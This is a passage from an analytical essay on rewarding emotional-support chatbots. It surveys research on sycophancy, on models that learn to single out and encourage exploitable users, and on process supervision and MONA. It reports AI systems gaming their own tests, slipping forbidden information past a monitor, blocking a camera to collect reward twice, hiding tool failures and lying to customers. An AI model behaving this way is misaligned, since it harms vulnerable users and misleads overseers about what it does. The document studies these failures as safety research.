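- The simulated users differ widely, so the chatbot can't rely on one trick that pleases everybody.
- The chatbot didn't raise its score just by writing longer replies.

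The first reason helps a developer who reads the reasoning and is willing to overrule it, but explaining the score doesn't stop it from rising predictably when the chatbot flatters someone. The third reason rules out only one hack. The second is the strongest, but a varied population protects only against tricks that work on everyone, and a chatbot can still learn which tricks work on which users.

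The tests can't settle the matter, because by default the same model plays the user in training and in testing. The team's tests with a more reserved version of the user provide a partial check. This version's mood rose after 33% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the standard version. The best chatbot scored 59.6 with the reserved users and 79.2 with the standard ones, so a good deal of its skill carried over, at least to a harder character played by the same model. Training on the reserved users from the start produced a chatbot that did worse with both versions, which gives developers a practical reason to train on users who are easy to please.

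### Training on users who can be exploited

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment that looked for manipulation, which RLVER did not look for. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In the setting they call therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and the chatbot replies. A second language model then rates the reply from 1 to 10 as that user would.

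In each round of training, the chatbot talked to many simulated users. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot.

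Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to act on their temptations. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, told her it was only borrowing, and said it was proud of her. Similar behavior appeared when the team trained Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

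In those runs every user rewarded encouragement, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for therapy. They therefore made most users independent-minded people who rated good advice highly. The rest were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

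Some invented ratings show why this happens. Suppose exploitable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 3, while other users give encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. With 2% of users exploitable, the average ratings are:

- encourage everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- be honest with everyone: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90
- encourage only the exploitable users: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

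Treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward. It raises the average rating by only 0.12, which a developer watching overall ratings would hardly notice, but it raises each exploitable user's rating by 6.

In the main experiment, the chatbot had notes on each user that identified who was gullible, which made targeting easier. Follow-up experiments removed or changed the notes, and half the users in them were exploitable. The chatbot learned to target users by their favourite colour when that was the only sign of who was exploitable. When the signs were faint, it struggled to identify exploitable users from a single message but did so easily with two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it had to find out who was exploitable during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of exploitable users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

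Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data worked less well than the team had expected. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, although they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them for sycophancy or toxicity than the original model.

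The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the conversations that passed the filter were much milder than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from borderline cases among them. When the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, filtering stopped it from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch. This kind of filter does judge the chatbot's conduct, but only to exclude examples. User ratings still determined which of the remaining conversations counted as good.

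This experiment strongly supports the third premise but provides almost no evidence for the second. Williams and colleagues built users who reward bad advice, so the experiment couldn't show how many real people do. It does show that a well-behaved model, trained with a simple method, learns to find such users even when there are very few of them.

Therapy-talk conversations also last only one turn, in which the user writes and the chatbot replies. The chatbot therefore can't use one reply to set up manipulation in a later one. The team tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two. Williams and colleagues expect this to change with better algorithms.

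### Two live products

Meta has run a similar experiment on its users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, then used its predictions as part of the reward. The rest came from models of helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The team tried three weights for hearts and tested each resulting chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

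| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Real users gave more hearts, but helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, models also began ending their messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. This is fairly harmless, but it is reward hacking, and it came from real users' habits. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely like being refused.

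Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They interpret this as a sign of long-term satisfaction. It may be, but users who have come to depend on the chatbot also stay, and the figures don't distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

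OpenAI's experience was more serious. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's instructions on Sunday the 27th. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

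The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, so it probably made the shift larger. This was the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm the thumbs data caused. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum that quotes the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

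Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result, much as RLVER uses one simulator for both training and evaluation.

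### Are real people harder to move?

One objection to the simulations is that language models playing users are easier to persuade than real people. A real Dana has a history with her sister and won't drop it because a chatbot was nice to her. Some recent evidence supports this objection, including *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued covertly against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

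In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they chose to give. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects researchers measure haven't shown up outside their studies.

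There is also contrary evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly, which looks more like persuasion than manipulation under Simon's distinction. People in such studies have also agreed to the conversation.

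These results count against one version of the worry, in which a chatbot gradually talks a user into something they don't want. They are much weaker evidence about user-state rewards, which give a chatbot no reason to argue with anybody. The easiest way to please Dana is to agree with what she already thinks about her sister, and being hard to persuade gives her little protection against that. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had to argue against people's opinions, while the sycophantic one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments agreed with them, and after eight rounds people were measurably surer of themselves.

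The objection also assumes that only the average user matters. Williams and colleagues found manipulation even when just 2% of users were exploitable. The share of real users who are exploitable is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Most of these people may be able to recognise bad advice, but they are a large part of the public that emotional-support chatbots are meant to serve.

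There is less evidence on dependence. People said they would return to the sycophantic chatbot, and some Claude users relied on it for every message they sent. None of these studies shows whether the reward causes dependence, which would require comparing, over several months, users of a chatbot trained on mood with users of one trained another way.

### The case for rewarding outcomes

Outcomes still matter despite these problems. People come to a support chatbot to feel better and manage their lives better, and good technique matters only because it helps them do so. Reflecting Dana's feelings has no value if it leaves her no better off. Designers therefore need evidence about results, not just their own preferences, to justify any rubric for good conduct.

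People also differ in ways that no general rubric captures. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two users who have each given a bad presentation and are told, "Don't be too hard on yourself." One, a perfectionist, feels that the remark makes light of their responsibility, while the other takes it as encouragement. An outside judge may well rate the reply highly in both cases because it sounds kind.

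Ye and colleagues tested this with 183 conversations between real people and chatbots, which the people rated. When the judge model Qwen3-235B saw only the text, its scores for mood improvement had a correlation of 0.43 with the users' own. The correlation rose to 0.61 when the model also had the user's profile and a simulation of their inner reactions. For scores of whether the replies suited the user, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Taking the user's point of view clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for error in a reward. Users also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the study measures their satisfaction rather than whether they benefited.

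Respect for users is another reason to take their reports seriously. If Dana says a conversation helped but it scores as unhelpful on a rubric, it isn't obvious that a developer should trust the rubric over Dana. Sharma and colleagues, who document the harm that user approval can hide, also warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's may disempower the user, even with good intentions. A developer who ignores what users say about their own lives takes a similar risk.

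Outcome rewards can be designed to limit the incentive to please users. *EIBench* (2026) gives its simulated users two scores, one for how upset they are and one for their relationship with the chatbot, and sets a realistic target for each. If a user's anger starts at 80 and the target is 30, the chatbot earns half marks for lowering it to 55. Lowering it to 10 earns no more than lowering it to 30, so the chatbot gains nothing by pleasing users beyond the target. Some scenarios put the chatbot under pressure to give way on something it should refuse. The target in these scenarios is a calmer user who is still willing to talk, rather than a delighted one. *EIBench* tested 15 models and found them good at comforting users but weak at holding boundaries. Training on this reward raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from −22.4 to +22.4.

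The formula still measures only the user's state, so it can't distinguish a user who calmed down because the chatbot refused kindly from one who calmed down because it gave in. It works only if the simulated user stays dissatisfied when the chatbot gives in.

The argument from welfare supports rewarding lasting benefit, but that is hard to measure. Simulated users have no life after the conversation, and many other things affect how real users are doing a month later. Suppose that asking about drinking, rather than promising to be there, raises a person's wellbeing a month later by 1 point out of 100, while everything else in people's lives gives the scores a standard deviation of 20. A developer would need about 6,300 people for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and training involves a vast number of such comparisons. Han and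 colleagues likewise warn that very long-term signals, including retention, are much harder to model than hearts.

So developers who want to reward lasting benefit will mostly have to reward something they can measure sooner. Mood and approval are the easiest to measure, but a chatbot can raise both by telling people what they want to hear.

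## The alignment argument for supervising process

Developers who can't measure lasting benefit can instead leave results out of the reward and score each step by how sensible it looks before its results are known. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argued for doing this across machine learning. Ought was building an AI research assistant, but most of the post's reasoning also applies to counselling.

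People can trust a piece of work because similar work has turned out well, or because they understand how it fits together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had launched many telescopes and kept the design that worked. Ought draws the same contrast for an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on financial returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools for assessing them thoroughly.

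Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred process supervision for two reasons. First, outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect for many important tasks. They had in mind policy and long-range forecasting, but the same problem applies to finding out how a user is doing a month later. Second, they expected capable systems to game outcome measures. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers measure whether things seem good, and training then pushes systems to seem good in whatever way is easiest.

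They also expected developers to be strongly tempted to supervise outcomes. A system trained end to end on a metric will almost always score higher on it than a system that wasn't. If a company compares two support chatbots by users' mood, the one trained on mood will probably score higher.

Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) gives a simpler version. The AI has to produce a plan that looks good to humans, and it is rewarded for whether the plan makes sense to them, not for how the plan works out. An AI trying to raise its score would have to manipulate one fairly simple event, a person reading a plan and approving it. It would gain nothing by manipulating the much more complicated world (for a support chatbot, mainly the user) in which people carry out the plan.

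### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with the claim that training reinforces whatever raised the reward. The experiments on user ratings support this, including the one in which a chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice.

The next claim is that if real consequences feed into the reward, training will reinforce manipulation that nobody has noticed. Suppose the chatbot happens to hint that Dana's friends don't really understand her. She relies on the chatbot a little more and leaves the conversation happier, so the score goes up and such hints become more likely. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes how this could escalate in a more powerful system. The AI does something slightly harmful by chance, and is reinforced because it helps with the task. Over many rounds, the AI becomes bolder and harder to catch.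 The argument applies only to manipulation that goes unnoticed, because a developer who spots it can lower the score.

The last claim is that process supervision can prevent this. If a judge scores each step before seeing its effects, and each score counts only toward that step, training will reinforce only steps that look good to the judge. When the chatbot hints about Dana's friends, its reward for the hint doesn't depend on her reaction, which the judge hasn't seen, or on the warm exchanges that follow. A subtle hint might still get past the judge, but it would score no higher than an honest reply that looked equally good, so the reward wouldn't favor it.

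The argument requires two separate measures: scoring each step before its outcome is known, and giving that step no credit for later scores. If a developer uses step scores like those of Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues in ordinary reinforcement learning, which does credit steps for later scores, the model learns a process that looks good at each step and also sets up high scores later.

### MONA

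Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the argument into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it. Training gives each action credit only for its own score (myopic optimization), but the judge tries to look far ahead when giving that score (non-myopic approval).

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward. In *multi-step hacking*, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but not enough alone. Flattering Dana about her quarrel with her sister is a single-step hack if the judge likes flattery. Stirring up the quarrel in one reply to comfort her in the next is a multi-step hack. MONA targets only multi-step hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be much harder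 to detect, partly because an early step can undermine the judging of a later one.

Let sₜ be the situation at step t, aₜ the action, and T the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ γ·r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²·r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(s_T, a_T) ]

where E means the expected value and γ is the discount. MONA looks for the action that maximizes

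r_I(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and r_A is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval replaces all later rewards.

Under the rubric that rewards comforting a distressed user, a reply that settles Dana's worry would earn 1 point now and nothing next turn. A reply that soothes her for the moment but keeps her upset about the grievance would earn 0.9 now and 1 next turn. With γ = 0.95, ordinary training values the first reply at 1 and the second at 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, so it favours keeping her upset. MONA, with no approval added, compares only the immediate rewards of 1 and 0.9, so it favours settling her worry.

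Approval has to restore the good reasons for patience that a short horizon removes, such as the reason to ask Dana about her drinking. Farquhar and colleagues allow it to come from almost any source, including a hand-written rule, a person's rating, a model trained on people's preferences, or even a research project that takes months. The AI may explain its action before the judge scores it, though this makes single-step hacking more likely. Only the action's observed result should be excluded as a basis for approval. They note that this rules out several automatic ways of producing step scores, including Math-Shepherd's.

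### What each agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper makes the difference between the two methods precise. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could get a higher reward by controlling that thing directly. The theorem numbers situations so that sₜ is the one that action aₜ immediately brings about, and it compares the incentives at that moment:

- An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …, s_T and on rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T.
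- A MONA agent has a control incentive on sₜ and on the immediate reward and approval at step t, but not on sₜ₊₁, …, s_T or rₜ₊₁, …, r_T.

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. In ordinary training, a path aₜ → sₜ → sₜ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ runs to every later reward rⱼ, so the agent has a control incentive on every state along it. Under MONA, only the two rewards at step t count. The action still affects later states, but the agent has no control incentive on them because no path through them leads to a reward that counts.

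If sₜ is the conversation up to and including the chatbot's latest reply, and Dana's answer belongs to sₜ₊₁, then ordinary training gives the chatbot a reason to influence her answer, but MONA doesn't. MONA does give it a reason to influence the rater's approval, since, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the agent still gains by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

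So it matters a great deal who the rater is. If approval comes from Dana's own thumbs-up, the chatbot gains by impressing her, and shortening the credit horizon does not protect her. MONA's short horizon would have changed nothing in the single-turn therapy-talk experiments, where the simulated user did the rating. Replacing the user with a competent judge as the rater might have changed a lot.

The theorem describes incentives, but a model's behaviour can have other sources. A chatbot may already have learned manipulative habits from its pretraining text, and MONA training won't necessarily remove them. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well, and then be able to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for such plans, but because of it they couldn't prove that MONA rules out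 any particular class of hacks.

### An experiment with software tests

In their clearest experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets a programming problem in plain English. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then writes a program. A second copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program score.

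One problem in the collection is to determine whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. A model could write ten valid, correct tests that each use a different isosceles triangle, and a program that always answers "True" would pass them all. Neither step alone would earn the full reward, since the trivial program fails on varied tests and the easy tests help the model little without a program that exploits them.

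To see why the two methods differ, suppose a full set of correct tests earns 0.1, whether or not the tests are varied, and the model's honest programs pass 60% of varied tests.

| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | What ordinary training credits to the first step | What MONA credits to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tests with one repeated answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

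Under both methods, the judge who scores the tests can't tell easy ones from harder ones. Ordinary training still rewards the model for writing easy tests, while MONA gives it no incentive to prefer either kind.

The results followed this pattern. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same scores. The models trained in the ordinary way earned more reward by writing correct but overly simple tests, and their programs did badly on high-quality tests not used in training. The MONA models earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both groups tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary group learned it.

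This result may not generalize far. The model was already good at programming, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. The team thinks this subtly affected what the models explored. The task also has just two steps, and it still allows a single-step hack. The model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test, and MONA does nothing to discourage this.

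MONA did not teach the models to write varied tests, because the score didn't reward them. The models wrote reasonable tests because they already tended to. A support chatbot would presumably keep any bad habit that its judge couldn't see.

### When approval depends on what happened

In a second experiment, the model had to summarize a case without including a fact it wasn't allowed to use, then decide the case from the summary alone. A monitor checked the summaries. Models given ordinary training included the forbidden information without the monitor detecting it and used it in their decisions, while MONA models decided without it.

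Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. They had a second model, which they no longer trained, finish the task from each summary, and they used the result as the summary's score. Credit still stopped at the step, but hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries that steered the second model's decision. A short credit horizon is therefore not enough if the judge scores a step by playing out its consequences.

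They describe several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to a reply to Dana.

| How the judge arrives at the score | For a reply to Dana |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | A supervisor asks whether she could take over from here and help Dana |
| Predicts how useful the step is, given that the AI will carry on | A supervisor asks whether the reply should help, with the chatbot writing the next one |
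| Leaves the prediction to a stronger predictor | A panel of clinicians or a prediction market forecasts how Dana will be |
| Finishes the task themselves and scores the result | A supervisor takes over the conversation with a simulated Dana and scores how it ends |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator | The chatbot completes the conversation with a simulated Dana |
| Has the AI finish the task in reality | The chatbot completes the conversation with Dana herself |

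The main experiments used the method in the second row. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because people can usually evaluate a plan they couldn't have come up with. One risk of stronger predictors is that traders in a prediction market might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, without mentioning that it is a hack.

RLVER, which rewards a simulated user's final mood, belongs near the bottom of the table. If the simulator were perfect, this reward would give a model much the same incentives as ordinary training in the real world. An imperfect simulator keeps the model from learning tricks that depend on features of real people missing from the simulator, but the model can still learn whatever improves the simulated user's mood.

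### How good the judge's foresight has to be

An agent trained with MONA learns about the future only from the judge's approval, so a poor judge should produce a poor agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA need not reduce performance if the judge is perfect. If approval equals the future reward an expert could expect from that point on, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, so a perfect expert produces a perfect agent. This is a stronger guarantee than imitation allows, because an agent that only copies an expert can at best match it.

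In these proofs, however, "reward" means the reward the designers wrote down, and if that reward is faulty, an expert at earning it will exploit its flaws. The judge therefore has to predict what would happen under the behaviour the designers want. In a third environment, the team ensured this by calculating approval from a policy that didn't cheat.

That environment, called Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that pushes a box in front of the camera can drop in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents with a credit horizon of one step pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the short-sighted agents less reliable. Even with large errors, the team could find a horizon at which the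 agent did the task well and didn't cheat.

The best horizon depends on the problem, and a longer one doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They advise making each step the largest unit that the judge can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well short of what an agent would need to do serious harm in a single step. In a support conversation, the natural unit is a single reply.

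Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real developer would have. In the MONA team's released data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA with perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath trained two simple models, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

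I would not read much into the absence of cheating there, and neither does Heath, who points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most configurations were run only once. The experiment does show that good results with a perfect judge don't predict how much an agent can learn from a mediocre one.

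### Objections and replies

Byrnes accepts that the method solves the narrow problem it targets, in which training gradually strengthens small, unnoticed acts of manipulation. But because he expects future AI to learn rather like the human brain does, he doubts that this achieves much. He warns that his doubts may not apply to systems built on language models.

He objects first to the word "process". If an AI thinks privately for an hour and then prints a proposed step, the printout is the outcome of a process nobody has seen. He writes that calling this process supervision is "almost a shell game". Supervising the AI's visible reasoning as well may not solve the problem, because training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues mention proposals to limit such training for this reason.

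In an exchange with Byrnes collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky argues that process supervision doesn't require seeing inside the AI. In his version, the AI usually just carries out its next step, and training ignores the result. Occasionally, at random, a judge stops the AI, has it propose several alternative next steps, and rates them without knowing how any would turn out. The AI may have many opportunities to misbehave, but training never rewards it for doing so.

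Byrnes replied with the case of an AI with internet access that breaks into a website, reads a textbook it hasn't paid for, and uses what it learned to propose an excellent first step. The judge approves the step and so reinforces the break-in. Karnofsky suggested restricting what the AI can do while it prepares the alternatives. Byrnes came to regard this isolation as essential, so that the AI can't affect the world from when it starts a step until the step is judged.

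A chatbot scored on each reply meets this condition easily, because it can't affect Dana while it is writing a reply. A chatbot scored once for a whole session doesn't meet it, because by the time the judge reads the transcript, the chatbot has been influencing Dana for twenty minutes and the transcript includes her reactions.

Byrnes also expects the AI to learn to impress its judge. Its explanations to the judge would grow more elaborate, turn into subtle manipulation, and become false where the judge couldn't check them. Karnofsky accepts that training may reward steps that look better than they are. Neither is very worried, because looking good to an auditor is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control.

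That reassurance is much weaker for a support chatbot. Its designers mainly worry about replies that seem caring but aren't good for the user, and a reply that looks better to the judge than it is may be one of these. The method does shift the pressure from a distressed person to a supervisor, who is calmer, can take longer and can consult colleagues. I think this is a real gain, although it doesn't remove the pressure.

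Byrnes objects most strongly that an AI that cares only about how its next step looks will do well only if the judge can recognize the steps that move a project forward. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier about the temperature used to treat its bolts. The proposal may be brilliant, but a judge would have to know the whole design to pick it out from a million similar-looking ones. Questions are especially hard to assess because the judge can tell whether a question looks like it might resolve the AI's uncertainty, but not whether the AI is really uncertain.

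Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA has a drawback. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably never have taught it. Such moves are safe to learn in Go because the rules determine exactly who has won. When the reward may be wrong, experts can't tell whether a move that baffles them all is a discovery or a hack.

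This objection seems weaker for emotional support than for aeroplanes. A supervisor can read an entire conversation in a few minutes and know nearly everything the chatbot knows about Dana. Supervisors of human counsellors already judge whether a question was worth asking. A supervisor may still miss replies that work for reasons nobody understands yet, though few people would want a chatbot to try such replies on someone in distress. Supervision would take longer if the chatbot had talked to Dana every night for a year, because the supervisor would have to read all those conversations.

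The remaining objection is that even with perfectly accurate scores, the AI may learn the wrong goal, one that fits the rewards in training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. A judge's approval depends partly on what the judge expects to happen later, so an AI predicting that approval will learn to think about later events, and may adopt the goal of bringing some of them about. The short credit horizon does not prevent this as long as that goal also helps with the next score. Karnofsky concedes the problem remains, but thinks it less likely when training never rewards the pursuit of real-world results. Byrnes considers it a massive problem that needs a separate solution. No experiment with MONA has tested either view.

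### What MONA's designers recommend

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix sycophancy. When a chatbot picks the single reply that matches what the user believes, the hack takes one step, so MONA has no later rewards to cut off. They would combine MONA with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't evaluate unaided. Nearly all the harm measured so far in emotional-support experiments has been single-step, so for present chatbots the quality of the judging matters more than how many later rewards count toward each reply.

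They also advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking caused a catastrophe, so investing in better monitoring made more sense. They wrote this in January 2025 about models much weaker than today's.

They made an exception for cases where developers care deeply about a safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the monitor misses survives. A chatbot that talks to suicidal people arguably meets all three conditions.

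### The case for hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the reverse. It attributes sycophancy to ratings based on foresight. People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are guessing how things will turn out, and the AI has just influenced those guesses. A chatbot can therefore earn high ratings by making people too optimistic. The paper's method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

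Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the state of the world, and U(s, z) how well things go for a person in that state of mind in that world. Two averages then compete to be the reward:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from what the user now believes

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The user's state of mind affects the user's actions in both the foresight and hindsight values. In the foresight value, it also affects the assumed state of the world, which is why deception is rewarded. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot lies and makes a sale, the shopper expects a utility of 1 but in hindsight gets −1. If it is honest, it makes no sale and the utility is 0. The simulator can be inaccurate in many ways without rewarding lies, provided it doesn't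 use the chatbot's claims as input.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, while a larger Llama model simulated the customer and the world, and gave the ratings. Only the chatbot could see the table of product features. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, whereas a model trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of them had it.

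They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
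| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that served people well and one that misled them. This is some of the best evidence against user-state rewards, because the outcome was a matter of fact. The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was much smaller. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

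Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses a single-step hack in a way that makes multi-step hacks possible again. Once the reward depends on simulated consequences, a capable AI can learn to arrange them, as their model did when it steered the decision-maker that finished its task. For very capable systems, they consider it safer to keep relying on the judge's foresight and to reduce sycophancy by improving the judging. Liang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that alternative, because their raters knew less about the products than the chatbot did. A judge with the product table could have caught the lie before anyone bought a television.

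Hindsight also suits shopping better than emotional support. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, so the simulator doesn't need the conversation as input. But whether Dana sleeps without a drink next month may depend on the conversation, so a simulator would need it to predict her month. Training could then teach the chatbot whatever wording produces a favorable prediction. Relying on foresight avoids the simulator, but it requires a judge other than Dana who can recognize a good reply before she has answered it.

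## Rewarding counselling skill, and how much of the argument it satisfies

Therapy supervisors already score technique rather than the client's mood when they listen to a trainee's session and rate it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this scoring and trained a small chatbot on the scores. The Stanford team's experiment is a fairly direct test of process rewards because the scale comes from the profession, not the developers.

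### The scale and its automated judge

The CTRS covers 11 skills in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Four skills concern running the session: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, pacing, and assigning homework. Understanding, collaboration and interpersonal effectiveness (warmth, concern, professionalism) would matter in most kinds of therapy. The other four are more specific to CBT:

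- guided discovery, which means asking questions that let clients reach their own conclusions;
- focusing on key thoughts and behaviours;
- having a strategy for change;
- applying CBT techniques.

Raters score each skill from 0 to 6, with written descriptions for the even numbers. For agenda setting, for example, a therapist gets 0 for setting no agenda, 2 for setting a vague one, and 4 for agreeing on specific problems with the client. To get a 6, the therapist must also fit the agenda to the available time, set priorities, and follow them.

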